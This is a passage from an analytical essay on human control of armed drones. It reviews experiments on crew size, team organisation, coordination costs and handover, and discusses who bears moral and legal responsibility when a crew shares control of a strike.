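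This improvement applies only to disagreements, so the effect on all decisions is smaller. Participants chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time. Two such people would disagree on 44 per cent of trials if their errors were independent. If the more confident one were right in 60 per cent of those disagreements (an invented figure), the pair would be right 71 per cent of the time overall, a gain of four percentage points.

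Under the rule, a pair did worse than its better member when the two members' success rates differed by more than eight percentage points, or when neither member's confidence was a good guide to whether they were right. In Uruzgan, the rule would probably have favoured the colonel who urged an attack over the analysts, who became less sure about the children.

The extremely small p-values that Nguyen and colleagues report exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because the statistical tests treat the pairs as independent even though each person belongs to 79 of them. The researchers acknowledge that status and people's opinions of each other's competence could change the result in real pairs. Real pairs also need time to compare their answers, which the experiment left out because a computer made the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that two people's judgements contain useful information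 that one person's lack, but it does not show that a team can combine them before it has to act.

### Could one person do both jobs?

Armed forces have also studied the opposite change, from two operators to one. In 1998 the US Army published two experiments in *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*. In one, four two-person crews each flew three simulated missions of eight to ten hours. Their performance didn't decline over a mission or from one mission day to the next, although they may have had problems at night. In the other, 16 people each worked alone at a station designed for one operator. They had problems with training, and the researchers linked simulated crashes to training, small displays and split attention.

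These were separate experiments, so they can't show whether the lone operators did worse, or by how much. But crashes from split attention are what we would expect if the argument for a team is right. Walters and French (2005), in *Estimating the Effects of Crew Number and Crew Fatigue*, add some support for larger crews. They ran a computer model of drone operators through more than 400 missions and found that having fewer and more tired operators led to 33 per cent more mishaps and 11 per cent fewer detected targets. But those figures combine the effects of crew size and fatigue, and a tired crew of full size might have had many of the same mishaps.

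The best case for a single operator concerns the Shadow, a US Army reconnaissance drone. When it was studied, one person flew it and monitored its health while another ran the camera. *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation* (Cummings, Marquez and Visser, 2007) models how busy each operator was, using interviews, checklists and observation. Operators and instructors checked the model twice. The basic scenario was an eight-hour mission with five targets, each of which took about 20 minutes to find and 30 minutes to track. The researchers wanted to keep each operator's utilisation below 70 per cent.

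| | Vehicle operator | Camera operator | One operator with new automation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a target | 9% | 85% | 60% |
| Tracking a target | 16% | 84% | 44% |
| Engine failure at 3,000 feet | 33% | 22% | 42% |
| Engine failure at 2,000 feet | 67% | 44% | 83% |
| Engine failure at 1,500 feet | 89% | 22% | 89% |

Having two operators evidently did not prevent overload, because the work was so unevenly divided. During a search, the camera operator was over the limit while the vehicle operator had almost nothing to do. Giving both jobs to one operator would have made things worse. The current figures add up to 94 per cent for searching and 100 per cent for tracking, which leaves no time for anything unexpected. The average wait during a search would rise from almost three minutes to more than seven, according to the simple queueing formula used earlier, with demands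 of 30 seconds each.

The vehicle operator might seem the obvious person to take some of the camera work. Cummings and colleagues argue against this because moving the camera and understanding the picture belong together. Someone who had to explain every camera movement to a colleague would be even busier. They looked to automation and better displays instead, and their main proposals were these:

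- A camera lock that stays on a target when something briefly hides it. Operators didn't use the existing lock because it was unreliable and swung the camera away when it failed. The researchers guessed that a good one would cut the camera operator's workload by half.
- Flight controls that automatically put the aircraft in the best position for the view the operator wants.
- Software that detects the infrared flash of gunfire and saves the video, so that an operator who was looking elsewhere can replay it.
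- A map and a side view of the route that show terrain, weather, forbidden airspace and how far the remaining fuel will take the aircraft.
- Health monitoring that warns of a failure before it happens.

With these and some smaller changes, the model puts a lone operator's workload at 60 per cent during a search, well below the camera operator's workload with a colleague in the next seat. This estimate seriously challenges the idea that an overloaded operator needs another person, but it has not been tested. The reductions are based on the researchers' own judgement, which they say needs further work, and the new displays existed only as drawings.

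The model also leaves out communication, although Cummings and colleagues note that it can be intense in combat and harm performance. In recordings of combat missions, most communication was unnecessary chatter between the two operators, which would disappear with a single operator. But that person would still have to take all the calls from troops and commanders. If communication affects workload as much as Adams thinks, the omission is serious.

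Emergencies look manageable in the model partly because the crew abandons the mission when one occurs. A lone operator would be over the workload limit at low altitude, but at 1,500 feet would be no busier than the vehicle operator already was, and for no more than about 90 seconds. Abandoning the mission is reasonable for a drone that only takes pictures. But if an armed drone's engine fails while its missile is in the air, somebody has to guide the missile during the same 90 seconds.

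### Shared robots or separate ones

Experiments with many machines have often compared different kinds of team instead of comparing a team with one person. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), 48 people worked in pairs, and each pair supervised 24 simulated robots. The robots explored a disaster site on their own while the operators watched small video feeds for victims. An operator who spotted a victim selected the robot, steered it by hand if necessary and marked the victim on a map.

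Half of the pairs were sector teams, in which each person had 12 robots and couldn't see the partner's video. The others were pool teams, in which both people saw all 24 feeds and could take any robot that the partner wasn't steering. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions in the same room and was free to talk.

| | Sector teams | Pool teams |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found, victims missed and marking errors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
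| Average reported workload | Higher | Lower |
| Workload of the more heavily loaded member | Higher | Lower |
| Talking per session | 53 seconds | 178 seconds |
| Steering by hand per person and session | 19.4 minutes | 17.6 minutes |

Pool teams talked more than three times as long and still reported less workload, especially less effort and frustration. Sharing seems to have reduced their workload more than the extra coordination added to it. But they found no more victims, even though a shared queue should in theory shorten waits. Having twice as many video feeds to watch may have offset that advantage.

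The amount of talking varied widely between teams, and some didn't talk at all. Only in pool teams did those that talked more tend to make fewer errors, and the link was modest. Gao and colleagues suggest that pool members were checking each other's work. Sector teams had less chance to do this because neither person could see the video behind the other's marks.

Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, let thirty pairs choose how to share 24 robots in a similar search. Some pairs controlled all the robots jointly, some divided them, and others switched between the two. Pairs with joint control found more victims and marked them more accurately than pairs who divided the robots, but they also missed more victims.

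Much of that difference may have come from the robots. In half of the pairs, the robots planned their own routes, and those pairs found more victims and missed more of them because the robots covered more ground. Eight of the 11 pairs that controlled their robots jointly had such robots, compared with three of the 12 that divided them. Wang and colleagues report one fairer comparison, which takes account of the kind of robot and the area explored. Whether a pair shared or divided its robots still affected the number of victims found, but the effect only just reached statistical significance.

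### What backup adds

Gao and colleagues think that pool teams had lower workloads because of backup behaviour, meaning that one member takes over or corrects a teammate's work when the teammate is overloaded or mistaken. The evidence is indirect. Compared with sector teams, pool teams had a larger gap between the two members' scores, and their more burdened member reported less workload. One would expect both results if the better searcher took on more of the work.

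The researchers built a simulation in which an event joins a queue whenever a victim appears on a robot's camera. An operator who handles the event either marks the victim correctly or makes an error. If the operator takes too long, the victim counts as missed. Sector teams have two queues and pool teams have one. If a wrongly marked victim appears again, an operator may notice and correct the mark. In a pool team, either person can correct it, and talking to each other raises the chance of a correction but makes the task take longer.

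The researchers say that including backup significantly improved the simulation, probably because simulated partners could then help each other and fix each other's mistakes, as real pool members apparently did. With backup included, the simulated numbers of victims found, victims missed, errors and corrections didn't differ significantly from the real ones. This is a fairly weak test of the simulation, because the researchers had set many of its values from the same experiment.

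They then used the simulation to test when backup matters. If one operator's robots found most of the victims, a sector team left that operator overloaded while the other had time to spare, but a pool team spread the work. If one operator took several times as long over each victim, that person was eventually busy about three times as long as the partner in a sector team, but only about one and a half times as long in a pool team. When the work arrived evenly, backup helped little, and sector teams balanced the work better, particularly if one member of the pool team was slacking. Earlier research cited by Gao and colleagues even found that helping can do harm, because helpers neglect their own tasks.

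Combat is likely to spread work unevenly between operators. If one operator watches the front of a house and another the back, all the activity may suddenly shift to the back. The simulation suggests that the operator watching the front should be able to help. This requires access to the other camera view and permission to act on it. The analysts in the Uruzgan case could see the camera view but did not have permission to act on what they saw.

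A later experiment, described in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015), tested flexible teams with real people. There were ten teams of three, and each operator controlled three simulated vehicles. A scout vehicle first had to identify each unknown contact on a map. Another vehicle then dropped aid if the contact was friendly or attacked if it was a threat. In one arrangement, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type. In the other, each controlled one of every type and could handle a contact alone.

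The specialised teams were faster overall and did better when contacts appeared every 30 seconds, while the flexible teams did better when contacts came in two bursts. This fits the idea that flexibility helps when work is unpredictable. However, the printed F value for the overall difference, 1.484, is far too small for the accompanying p-value of less than 0.01. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error.

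Flexible teams also duplicated more work, sending two vehicles to the same contact an average of 17 times per session, compared with ten times in specialised teams. In a second experiment, tools for sharing information reduced this duplication, lowered workload and improved performance. Members of a flexible team therefore need a way to see who is doing what.

### How far the results carry over to weapons

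Most of these experiments used beginners. The Toronto participants were all students, as were 33 of the 48 people who searched for victims in pool and sector teams. Beginners may benefit from a second person because they are still learning the controls, which would exaggerate the value of a team. On the other hand, 20 of the 24 pairs in those teams were strangers, and a crew that has trained together should coordinate better. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

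The sessions were also short. A 25-minute search can't show what happens after six hours of watching a quiet street, when two bored operators might each assume the other is paying attention. The Army's 1998 crews flew long missions, but there was no matching group of lone operators to compare them with.

Burke and colleagues argue that researchers should study rescue robots in the field with real rescue workers, because the work is physically and emotionally demanding in ways that a laboratory isn't. The same surely applies to combat. The simulators also made teamwork easier than it often is in war. The Toronto pairs sat side by side and could say anything at any time, whereas the team in the Uruzgan case had to relay messages through one another.

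None of the experiments on teams paused the action to ask participants what was going on, as Endsley would. Researchers instead recorded times, errors, glances and conversations. These measures show that the Toronto pairs finished sooner, but not whether the pairs understood the situation better or just had two people to share the work. This matters for the fifth premise, which is about acting on awareness as well as acting fast.

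Participants came closest to using a weapon in the 2015 experiment with teams of three. To identify a contact, an operator looked at a picture of the terrain and chose which of two items appeared in it. If the contact was a threat, an operator centred crosshairs on the stationary target and fired. Nobody had to decide whether a man carrying a long object was a fighter, or whether to hold fire because a colleague thought there was a child beside him.

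## What coordination costs

Gao and colleagues' pool teams talked more than their sector teams and still reported less workload, so coordination evidently added little burden in that experiment. But the partners sat in the same room, and the victims did not move while the partners talked. The sixth premise of the case for team control is that coordination adds less burden than it relieves, and this has to hold in much harder conditions.

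The psychologist Ivan Steiner introduced a general term for what groups lose by working together. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), he took a group's potential productivity to be what its members could achieve if they combined their abilities as well as possible. Process loss is the amount by which the group falls short:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

If one operator can identify ten vehicles an hour, two could identify 20. If they identify only 16, their process loss is four, but they still identify six more than one operator would alone. The second operator adds nothing only when the loss reaches ten. Almost every team has some process loss, so the sixth premise is about how large that loss is.

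### Where the losses come from

The most visible demand of coordination is the time operators spend talking. If the operator watching the courtyard spends 15 seconds describing a man to a colleague, both lose 15 seconds. Coordination also takes attention when nobody is speaking, because each operator needs to know roughly what the other is looking at and whether the other has time to help.

Operators also wait for each other. If the pilot is busy half the time, about half of the camera operator's requests for a different view will have to wait, even though the pilot has plenty of spare time overall.

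Two people who share work can both answer the same call, or each can leave it to the other. Reducing either error tends to increase the other. For example, operators who hold back to avoid duplicating a colleague's work will miss more tasks.

People also tend to put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what, as when two operators watch the same screen. Psychologists call this social loafing. As an invented example, suppose a lone operator notices 80 per cent of the people who slip through the back door and misses 20 per cent. Two operators who watched just as carefully, and whose lapses were independent, would miss only 4 per cent. If each relaxed and noticed only 60 per cent, they would miss 16 per cent, barely better than the lone operator. Below about 55 per cent each, the pair would do worse than the lone operator. On a dull night, both operators' attention would probably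 lapse at the same times, which would make the pair worse still.

Larger teams have more pairs of people who might need to coordinate. In a team of *n* people, each can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Four people have six possible links between them, and ten people have 45. No team has to use them all, and armed forces avoid most of them by organising people in a hierarchy. If everyone except the leader reports to one superior, four people need only three links and ten people need nine.

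A hierarchy makes messages travel further. If nine people report to one leader and every pair in the group of ten has one message to exchange, the leader has to relay 36 messages between the others and handle nine of their own. Each relay also gives someone a chance to delay or alter the message, as happened to the reports of children before the Uruzgan strike.

### Two operators and one queue

In the earlier queueing example, demands that came 1.8 times a minute and took 30 seconds each waited four and a half minutes for a lone operator. A second operator can cut that wait to seconds, but the gain shrinks as coordination between the two adds time to each demand.

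| Who answers | Time per demand | How busy each operator is | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 30 seconds | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| Two operators with separate queues | 30 seconds | 45% | 25 seconds |
| Two operators with a shared queue | 30 seconds | 45% | 8 seconds |
| The same, with some coordination | 45 seconds | 68% | 38 seconds |
| The same, with more coordination | 60 seconds | 90% | 4.3 minutes |

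The first 15 seconds of coordination add half a minute to the wait, but the next 15 add more than three and a half minutes. With 30 seconds of coordination, each demand takes twice as long as it took the lone operator, so two people get through no more work than one. The team is also slightly slower, taking about five and a quarter minutes from a demand's arrival to its completion, compared with five minutes for the lone operator. If demands took more than 67 seconds each, the two operators couldn't keep up and the queue would keep growing.

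A shared queue loses its advantage over separate queues much sooner. If operators with separate queues hardly need to talk, the average wait stays at about 25 seconds. Sharing a queue shortens the wait only if it adds less than about 11 seconds to each demand.

The table also assumes that coordination takes time only from the operator handling the demand, but a conversation occupies both operators. If each demand takes 30 seconds of work and 15 seconds of conversation, it uses a full minute of their combined time, which is enough to keep both busy 90 per cent of the time. Those 15 seconds could therefore remove nearly all the benefit of the second operator.

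These results rest on the same assumptions as the single-operator queue, including random arrivals answered in order, and also assume that the two operators are equally fast. The main lesson doesn't depend on these details. Waits rise steeply near full capacity, so a coordination habit that is harmless in quiet hours can cause long delays in busy ones, and a crew can't tell from its quiet hours whether it coordinates efficiently enough. For example, with only one demand every two minutes, a pair that needed a full minute for each would keep people waiting just four seconds on average.

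### Talking to people outside the team

Much of an operator's talk is with people who don't share control of the aircraft. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler estimated how much of a pilot's time such talk would take if the pilot looked after four to 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. A flight north took seven radio calls to air traffic controllers, for example to ask permission to cross an airport's airspace.

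The researchers took call lengths from an earlier simulation with 12 licensed pilots. The 1,075 calls they used averaged about 14 seconds, including the controller's reply and, for most calls, the pilot's confirmation. The researchers then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft, counted the calls, and used the queueing formula to calculate the waits.

| Aircraft | Time the pilot spends on calls | Average wait before a call |
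|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot made calls without a break for eleven and a half minutes. This agrees with the earlier simulation, in which real pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the NASA-TLX scale. They often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency, although they made such errors with four aircraft too.

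The waits in the table are probably too long for the calls alone. The formula assumes that calls vary in length much more than the recorded ones did, and a standard correction reduces the 56-second wait to about 32 seconds. On the other hand, the imaginary pilot only talks and moves instantly from one call to the next, which Saephan and Sadler admit is unrealistic. A pilot who also had to watch the aircraft would reach the limit sooner.

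A second pilot could help considerably here, because calls about one aircraft rarely depend on calls about another. If two pilots handled six aircraft each, each pilot would spend 42 per cent of their time on calls, and the average wait would be about ten seconds, as long as the controllers could keep up with both. The analysis leaves out the time the two pilots would have to spend talking to each other. Each person added to a crew reduces the others' share of outside conversations but creates new conversations within the crew.

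### Organising a team so that it needs to talk less

Jean MacMillan, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who study military teams, call the workload of communicating within a team "communication overhead". In a 2004 chapter of the same name, they describe six-person command teams that communicated less and performed better when they needed less coordination. This supports organising the work so that people have less to discuss. Simply telling a team to talk less wouldn't necessarily improve its performance, because its members would still need the information.

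Entin also worked on a series of experiments at the US Naval Postgraduate School that shows how an organisation can reduce the need to talk. In *Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control* (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999), 54 officers commanded a simulated landing in teams that had to clear mines, take two beaches and a hill, and capture a port and an airport.

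In the traditional organisation, six commanders controlled different kinds of forces, so an attack on a beach usually needed several commanders. The researchers used a computer model to design an alternative in which each commander had most of the forces their tasks required. They also tested a version of this design with four commanders. Most teams tried two of the three organisations.

| | Traditional, six commanders | Redesigned, six commanders | Redesigned, four commanders |
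|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on seven planned tasks | 84% | 91% | 80% |
| Score against anti-ship missile sites | 289 | 219 | 188 |
| Score against anti-aircraft missile sites | 156 | 116 | 125 |
| Successful enemy attacks | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

The redesigned team of six did best on the planned tasks, though chance could produce differences like these about one time in 12. The traditional teams scored highest on the missile sites, which appeared at places and times the teams could not predict, but these differences were even less reliable. If both patterns are real, practice in working together slows teams down on routine tasks but helps them when something unexpected happens. Officers in a previous experiment had predicted this. All nine teams chose the traditional organisation over redesigned ones, partly because they thought having to coordinate would stop commanders from concentrating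 too narrowly on their own tasks.

The clearest result is that teams of four let through nearly twice as many enemy attacks as teams of six. Four people have fewer links to maintain, but here this evidently did not make up for having two fewer commanders. The researchers could not tell whether the smaller teams did worse because their workload was higher or because they were less able to coordinate.

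Hocevar's *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* (2000) tested the explanation about unexpected events more directly. Six teams of six officers used both organisations, and each mission included four tasks that nobody had rehearsed, such as rescuing the crew of a fighter shot down at sea. Each required at least two or three commanders to act together within seven and a half minutes. On the unexpected tasks, teams scored 91 per cent under the traditional organisation and 86 per cent under the redesigned one. On the planned tasks, they scored 93 and 97 per cent respectively. With so few teams, neither difference was statistically reliable.

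Practice had a much clearer effect. In their second mission, teams took an average of 279 seconds on defensive tasks that required several commanders, down from 479 seconds in the first. Observers also rated their coordination much higher. The time and effort that coordination takes is therefore not fixed by a team's size or structure, since officers who had worked together for only a few hours were still reducing it substantially.

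Few experiments have varied both crew size and how the crew's work is divided. In *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) wrote that the best way to divide work among a crew flying several remotely piloted aircraft was still unknown. In *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design*, Tang, Palada, Ballard and colleagues (2025), including Neal, used a desktop simulation to examine how the demands of coordinating several aircraft among several operators affect the complexity of the work.

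This is close to a direct test of the sixth premise. Comparing crews of different sizes under the same task load shows how much relief extra people bring after subtracting the burden of coordinating them. Comparing crews of the same size that divide the work differently shows how much of that burden a better division could avoid. The comparison between four and six commanders could not separate these effects, because the smaller teams also divided their forces differently.

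### Do better teams talk less?

Several findings seem to contradict the idea that communication is mainly a burden. Sørensen's more effective teams communicated a great deal, and the rescue-robot operators who talked more about the task found the victim more often. Earlier reviews summarised by Marlow and colleagues (2018) also found that teams performed better when they shared more of the information that only some members had, and when they shared information more openly in general.

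Yet on the podcast MINDWORKS, the team researcher Nancy Cooke described good teams that talked less than poor ones. Members of the good teams knew one another's roles, so they could look at a situation and mention only what mattered.

The amount of talk is probably the wrong thing to measure. A message count would not distinguish a crew that sends 20 messages reporting where the children are from one that sends 20 asking who is meant to be watching the back door. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, Marlow and colleagues found that the quality of communication mattered more than its quantity, but they found this effect of quality only in teams that met face to face or already knew each other. This seriously limits how well the finding applies to drone crews, whose members may be thousands of kilometres apart.

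Comparing talkative teams with quiet ones can also mislead if some teams face harder conditions. An engine failure makes a crew talk more and perform worse, even if everything they say helps. In Cooke's research on drone crews, the best teams settled into stable patterns of communication, while teams with a heavy workload, a faulty link or members in different places had more variable ones. But *Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition* describes the variable patterns as flexible and adaptive, so they may have been a sensible response to those conditions.

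In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) studied management teams and found that the way they communicated predicted both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were, but only coordination predicted success. Managers can apparently tolerate some overload if it keeps everyone working towards the same plan. However, managers can usually answer a message an hour later, so the result is weak evidence that operators can tolerate overload when a missile is in the air.

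### Telling people before they ask

A team can share information with less talk if its members know what the others need. Entin and Serfaty called this implicit coordination, and Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) use their definition. Team members coordinate explicitly when they pass on information or resources on request, and implicitly when they anticipate the need. For example, a camera operator who sees the pilot preparing to turn might say, without being asked, that a wall will soon block the view.

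Researchers often measure team coordination with the anticipation ratio, which is the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. A crew that sends 30 reports and 10 questions has a ratio of three. A high ratio is not always good, because a crew can also reach it by sending many useless reports.

Whether it saves time to report information before a colleague asks depends on how often the colleague needs it. Suppose a report and a question each take five seconds, and both people have to pay attention throughout. An unrequested report then uses ten seconds of their combined working time, while a question and its answer use 20. If the colleague needs the information in eight cases out of ten, reporting every time uses ten seconds per case and waiting for questions uses 16 on average. If the colleague needs it in only three cases out of ten, waiting for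 questions uses six seconds on average, and the unrequested reports are mostly interruptions. The two approaches use equal time when the colleague needs the information in half of all cases.

That calculation counts only working time and assumes the colleague knows when to ask. An operator who has no idea there is a child in the courtyard won't ask about one. A fact that could stop an attack is worth reporting even if the report usually proves unnecessary.

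Anticipating what others need takes training. Rosen, Fiore, Salas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Tightly Coupling Cognition* that team members rely on shared mental models, or similar ideas of the task, the situation and each person's job. They also say that effective teams can switch from explicit to implicit coordination when workload is high, which reduces communication overhead when members have the least capacity for it. Members have to build this shared understanding beforehand, since nobody has time to explain their job during an attack. One way is to rotate trainees through every role, as RSI Europe does. A leader can also sum up the situation every few minutes so that members continue to understand it the same way.

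Even small crews need time to learn to coordinate. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, cites experiments by Cooke and others in which three-person drone crews generally needed four 40-minute missions before their performance levelled off. Crews formed for a single mission, or whose members change during it, may never reach that point. An army that wants the benefits of implicit coordination therefore has to keep crews together, which makes it harder to send people where they are most needed.

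Implicit coordination can also fail without anyone noticing. If one operator wrongly assumes that a colleague has seen a child, the silence seems normal to both of them, because they also say little when everything is going well. A crew can leave most things unsaid and still require the person who can fire to repeat back any report of a civilian. This takes a few seconds, but only for the most important messages.

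### Handing over control

Handover, the transfer of control from one operator to another, is a form of coordination in which one person has to pass on much of their understanding at once. In a review for the US Air Force, Tvaryanas found no human factors studies specifically on handover of unmanned aircraft, so some of the review's evidence comes from air traffic control and other work.

The main benefit of team control is that operators can rest, because people soon get worse at watching for rare events. Predator operators' reaction times rose by 7 to 18 per cent over an eight-hour shift, and 92 per cent of them reported moderate to total boredom. Tvaryanas suggests changing operators after six to ten hours, and cites a recommendation to limit continuous watching to less than four hours.

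The main cost is a temporary loss of awareness after a handover. In a 1959 air traffic control experiment, controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes in charge. Sharing control with the outgoing controller first, or watching and listening for a while, removed about half of this loss. Real controllers made errors most often in their first 15 minutes, and nearly half of all errors came within the first 30. The 30-minute figure may not reflect handovers, because half of the errors would fall in that period by chance if controllers worked for an hour at a time.

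Changing operators often keeps them fresh but increases the total time of poor awareness after handovers. Suppose an aircraft watches a street around the clock and each new operator takes five minutes to catch up. Hourly changes lead to two hours of poor awareness a day, compared with half an hour if operators change every four hours. Having each newcomer watch for ten minutes before taking over should reduce this loss, but it adds four hours of work a day with hourly changes, or one hour with changes every four hours. Army drone operators preferred longer turns because they felt they understood the tactical situation better.

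Some drone mishaps happened because the control station that took over had the wrong settings. Chris Lyman told the m:N Working Group that the Army also worries about handovers in the field. Before passing on a machine, soldiers have to verify that the person receiving it is authorized to control it and that an enemy hasn't compromised the system, though a crew in one room can skip most of these checks.

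Operators can also hand over an aircraft because they have too much to do. For flights with several aircraft, NASA's Langley Research Center plans to pass an "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator, so that one person can concentrate on it. Michael Politowicz told the m:N Working Group that the plan assumes the necessary tasks can be done quickly, and also considers whether they need sustained attention.

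Handing over the faulty aircraft takes much less explanation than keeping it and handing over the others. If an operator has ten aircraft and needs 30 seconds to describe each one, handing over the faulty one takes 30 seconds, while handing over the other nine takes four and a half minutes. But the operator who saw the fault develop then gives up the aircraft when that knowledge is most useful.

Tvaryanas proposes something similar, in which a colleague on call or a specialist emergency team takes over the difficult aircraft. Either option requires someone with time to spare. When the Air Force tested a control station that let one pilot and four sensor operators run four Predators, feedback suggested that changing tasks might require a second pilot.

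Handing over control can sometimes remove the need for coordination. Troops who need to see behind a wall could control the camera themselves instead of asking a distant sensor operator to look. Tvaryanas suggests this for cameras and, at the extreme, for weapons, hoping to reduce the risk of friendly fire. This would save the sensor operator a conversation but give soldiers under fire another task.

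The practice at Langley works better for mechanical faults than for difficult targets. An engine warning means much the same to any trained operator, and a checklist covers most of the response. The operator watching the courtyard, however, may have spent an hour learning which families live there and which of the men went inside. If the engine fails, it would probably be better for a colleague to take over the flying while that operator stays on the camera.

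## Who is responsible when control is shared

A crew can divide its work well, coordinate with little effort and keep everyone's workload manageable, yet still leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful attack. That would defeat part of the purpose of human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that meaningful human control matters because people can be responsible for decisions about force only if they have it.

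In an invented case, a drone's camera shows a man walking towards a checkpoint with something long on his shoulder. The pilot thinks it is a rocket launcher and reports it to the commander of the troops there. An analyst at another base, watching the same video, types that it may be a rolled carpet. The message goes to the mission coordinator, who is following several conversations at once in a program that highlights any message mentioning a weapon. The program doesn't highlight this one, and the coordinator never reads it. The commander asks whether the man is still approaching, hears that he is, and orders the attack. The pilot fires, and the object turns out to have been a carpet.

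### The problem of many hands

The worry about responsibility runs as follows.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of what they were doing and enough control over it.
2. When a team shares control, each member has only part of the knowledge and part of the control.
3. Each member's part may be too small to make that person responsible.
4. The team as a whole had enough of both, but a team is not a person whom a court martial can try.
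5. So perhaps nobody is responsible for a death that the team could have prevented.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives a standard version of the first step. A responsible person needs autonomy, knowledge and the capability to decide, and must be able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. Someone who could not have foreseen the outcome has an excuse. In the invented case, the analyst knew about the doubt but could not stop the missile. The pilot and the commander could have stopped the attack but did not know about the doubt. The coordinator could have connected them but did not know there was anything to pass on.

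The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Van Diggelen and colleagues make the same point about weapons when they concede that having more controllers makes it harder to designate someone as responsible, but they do not explain how a team could offset the problem.

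"Harder to designate" could mean that investigators will struggle to find out who did what, or that no one is responsible. Good records solve only the first problem. Investigators could see from a chat log within minutes where the analyst's message stopped, but they would still have to judge whether the coordinator did anything wrong by missing it.

The third step is the weakest, because responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share a task. If two people knowingly carry a bomb into a building, each is responsible for the deaths, even if neither could have carried it alone. Sharing a task removes responsibility only if the people involved are ignorant through no fault of their own, so much depends on whether somebody had a duty to find out about the carpet.

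### Making the commander answer

Thompson wanted to judge each official's own contribution, and thought that blaming only the person at the top or the whole group did not solve the problem. Armed forces rely heavily on holding the person at the top responsible. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) proposes to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet this duty. For an autonomous weapon, the commander must be able to understand its limits and explain them to the troops, restrict where and when it operates, and investigate any unexpected behavior.

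The standard includes what commanders should have known, so ignorance is not automatically an excuse. Miller, a US Army lawyer, adds that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have recognised as unreliable. The doctrine also covers every level of command, up to the civilian leadership. Dividing knowledge among ten people therefore doesn't remove responsibility, because putting that knowledge together is part of a commander's job.

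On this view, the commander at the checkpoint is responsible for the man's death if there was time to ask whether anyone watching disagreed with the pilot. If the man was only ten seconds away, the commander may be blameless. A more senior commander could also be responsible for letting crews use a chat program in which messages were known to get lost. Miller argues that an autonomous weapon's unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time, and the same could apply to a lost message.

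The doctrine doesn't fit the case neatly, because it makes commanders liable for crimes, and an honest mistake by the pilot probably isn't one. In Miller's example, a guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, which is probably not a violation of the law but does oblige the commander to investigate. The commander at the checkpoint would have to answer for the order itself, since the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari (2026) argues that with autonomous weapons this duty lasts until the attacker has identified the actual person or object under attack. If the same applies to a crew, a doubt about the target still matters after the commander has given the order.

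Another difficulty is that command responsibility requires effective control over subordinates. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) therefore describes the doctrine as hard to apply to weapons that act independently. It is easier to apply to human crews because people take orders, but an analyst may take orders from someone other than the commander. In the Uruzgan case, the analysts worked for a different unit from the ground commander, who could not train or discipline them.

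GIGA, a German research institute, objects that holding a single commander responsible can't capture the complex way responsibility is spread over everyone involved. That is a good reason not to blame the commander for everything, but it doesn't excuse one who had time to ask a question and didn't.

A force that satisfied this view would, as far as possible, put everyone who contributes to an attack under one commander. It would also require the commander to ask for disagreement before giving the order, and the coordinator to check with the analyst before answering.

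### At least one person who understands

A driver who is too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash, because of the earlier decision to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea from one person to the many who design and use a machine. Their tracing condition requires that at least one of these people

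- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them because of their role.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups meet both requirements, but no individual does, so there is a responsibility gap. A team can't divide this kind of understanding among its members the way it can divide situation awareness.

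However, the condition is about understanding the system, which for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can include its operators and their displays. It can be met even if nobody knew about the carpet, as long as someone was able to understand that the crew could lose track of a doubt in this way, and that he or she would have to answer for it. If the head of the squadron chose the chat program, knew that its highlighting drew attention away from other messages, and accepted responsibility for using it, then that person is responsible for the death, even if asleep when it happened. But if only the designers knew about the weakness and assumed that crews would read everything, while the head of the squadron had no way to discover it, then perhaps nobody meets the condition.

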